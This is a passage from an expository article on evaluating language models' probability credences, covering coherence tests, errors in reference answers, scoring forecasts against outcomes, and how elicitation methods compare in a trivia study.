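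These verbal problems also show how a reference can be at fault. The average error of the direct answers across all the models was 0.09 when the problems used numbers and 0.69 when they used words. Potash calculated the correct answers to the verbal problems from numbers that the models never saw. If "usually" stood for 70% and a model took it to mean 80%, its answer would count as wrong even if its reasoning was perfect. Potash notes that the coherence test avoids this problem because it compares a model only with itself.

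In another of his problems, DeepSeek gave the correct answer to a different question. The problem asked for the probability that a battery would keep most of its capacity if somebody chose slow charging for it, regardless of where it was made. The correct probability was 0.605, but DeepSeek answered 0.6735. That is 132/196, the share of slow-charged batteries in the records that kept most of their capacity. This share is too high because technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the production line that did better with it. DeepSeek answered all the component questions correctly, and combining those answers would have given 0.605.

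### What coherence leaves out

Even the most coherent model in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average error more than four times its average disagreement. An error of 0.34 would turn a probability of 0.70 into about 0.77.

The simplest tests are the easiest to pass with uninformative credences. A model passes the negation test if it has a credence of 0.5 in everything. It would fail a broader test, because three cities can't each have a probability of 0.5 of being Morel's birthplace. But a model that gives each city a probability of 1/3 passes that test, and its credences are no more informative.

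Coherent credences can also be worse than incoherent ones. Suppose Lyon and Paris are the only candidates for Morel's birthplace, and the correct probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the expected squared error per claim, which is the squared gap plus an unavoidable 0.21.

| Credence in Lyon | Credence in Paris | Coherent? | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.21 |
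| 0.8 | 0.4 | No | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.57 |

The second model is incoherent, but its probabilities are much closer to the correct ones than those of the last model, which passes every coherence test. Andrews stresses that coherence can't replace other kinds of evaluation, because a model can be perfectly coherent and still start from terrible beliefs.

### Scoring against outcomes

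We can test whether a model's credences are close to the truth by asking it about future events and calculating its squared error once we know the outcomes. The model can't have read the answers in its training text, and we don't have to choose a prior, count sentences or find a reference class.

We can also use the outcomes to test the reference. Suppose that for each of many forecasts, a model has a credence of 0.9 and the reference gives 0.7. Each time the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.01 and the reference's is 0.09. Each time it doesn't, the errors are 0.81 and 0.49. The totals are equal if exactly 80% of the events happen. If more than 80% do, the model was more accurate than the reference, and most of the 20-point gap came from error in the reference.

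This works only over many forecasts. Suppose the reference is right and each event has a probability of 0.7. In a single forecast, the overconfident model does better than the reference 70% of the time. Over ten independent forecasts, it does better 15% of the time and ties 23% of the time. Over about 100, it does better only around 1% of the time. If the forecasts all depend on one event, such as an election, we need far more than 100, because many of them will be right or wrong together. Even with thousands of forecasts, we learn only about the average, as with calibration.

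Outcomes can also help us choose between elicitation methods. Here are the mean squared errors from Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, which used questions with known answers instead of forecasts.

| Method | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.057 | 0.148 |

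Confidence stated with the answer did best for both models, but the worst method differed. Agreement can mislead because a model can repeat the same mistake. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight matched all three additional answers. A low error makes a method useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the method measures a credence, since a program with no beliefs could also score well.

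Andrews cites forecasting trials in which more consistent answers tended to be more accurate, and training models on the outcomes of forecasts also made their answers more coherent. Coherence may therefore be a useful indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known. But many claims can never be checked. If the records of Morel's birth are lost, for example, we can't score a credence that she was born in Lyon, and a model's success at forecasting elections may be weak evidence of how well it judges old biographies.

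The labels can be wrong too. Meyer and colleagues checked the answers their program had marked as errors and found that several were correct. For example, the program had rejected "James Hazell" because the answer key had only "Hazell". Correcting such mistakes and leaving out one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. A model with DeepSeek's answers and an average credence of 0.91 would have seemed 5 points too confident under the original labels and almost perfectly calibrated under the corrected ones.
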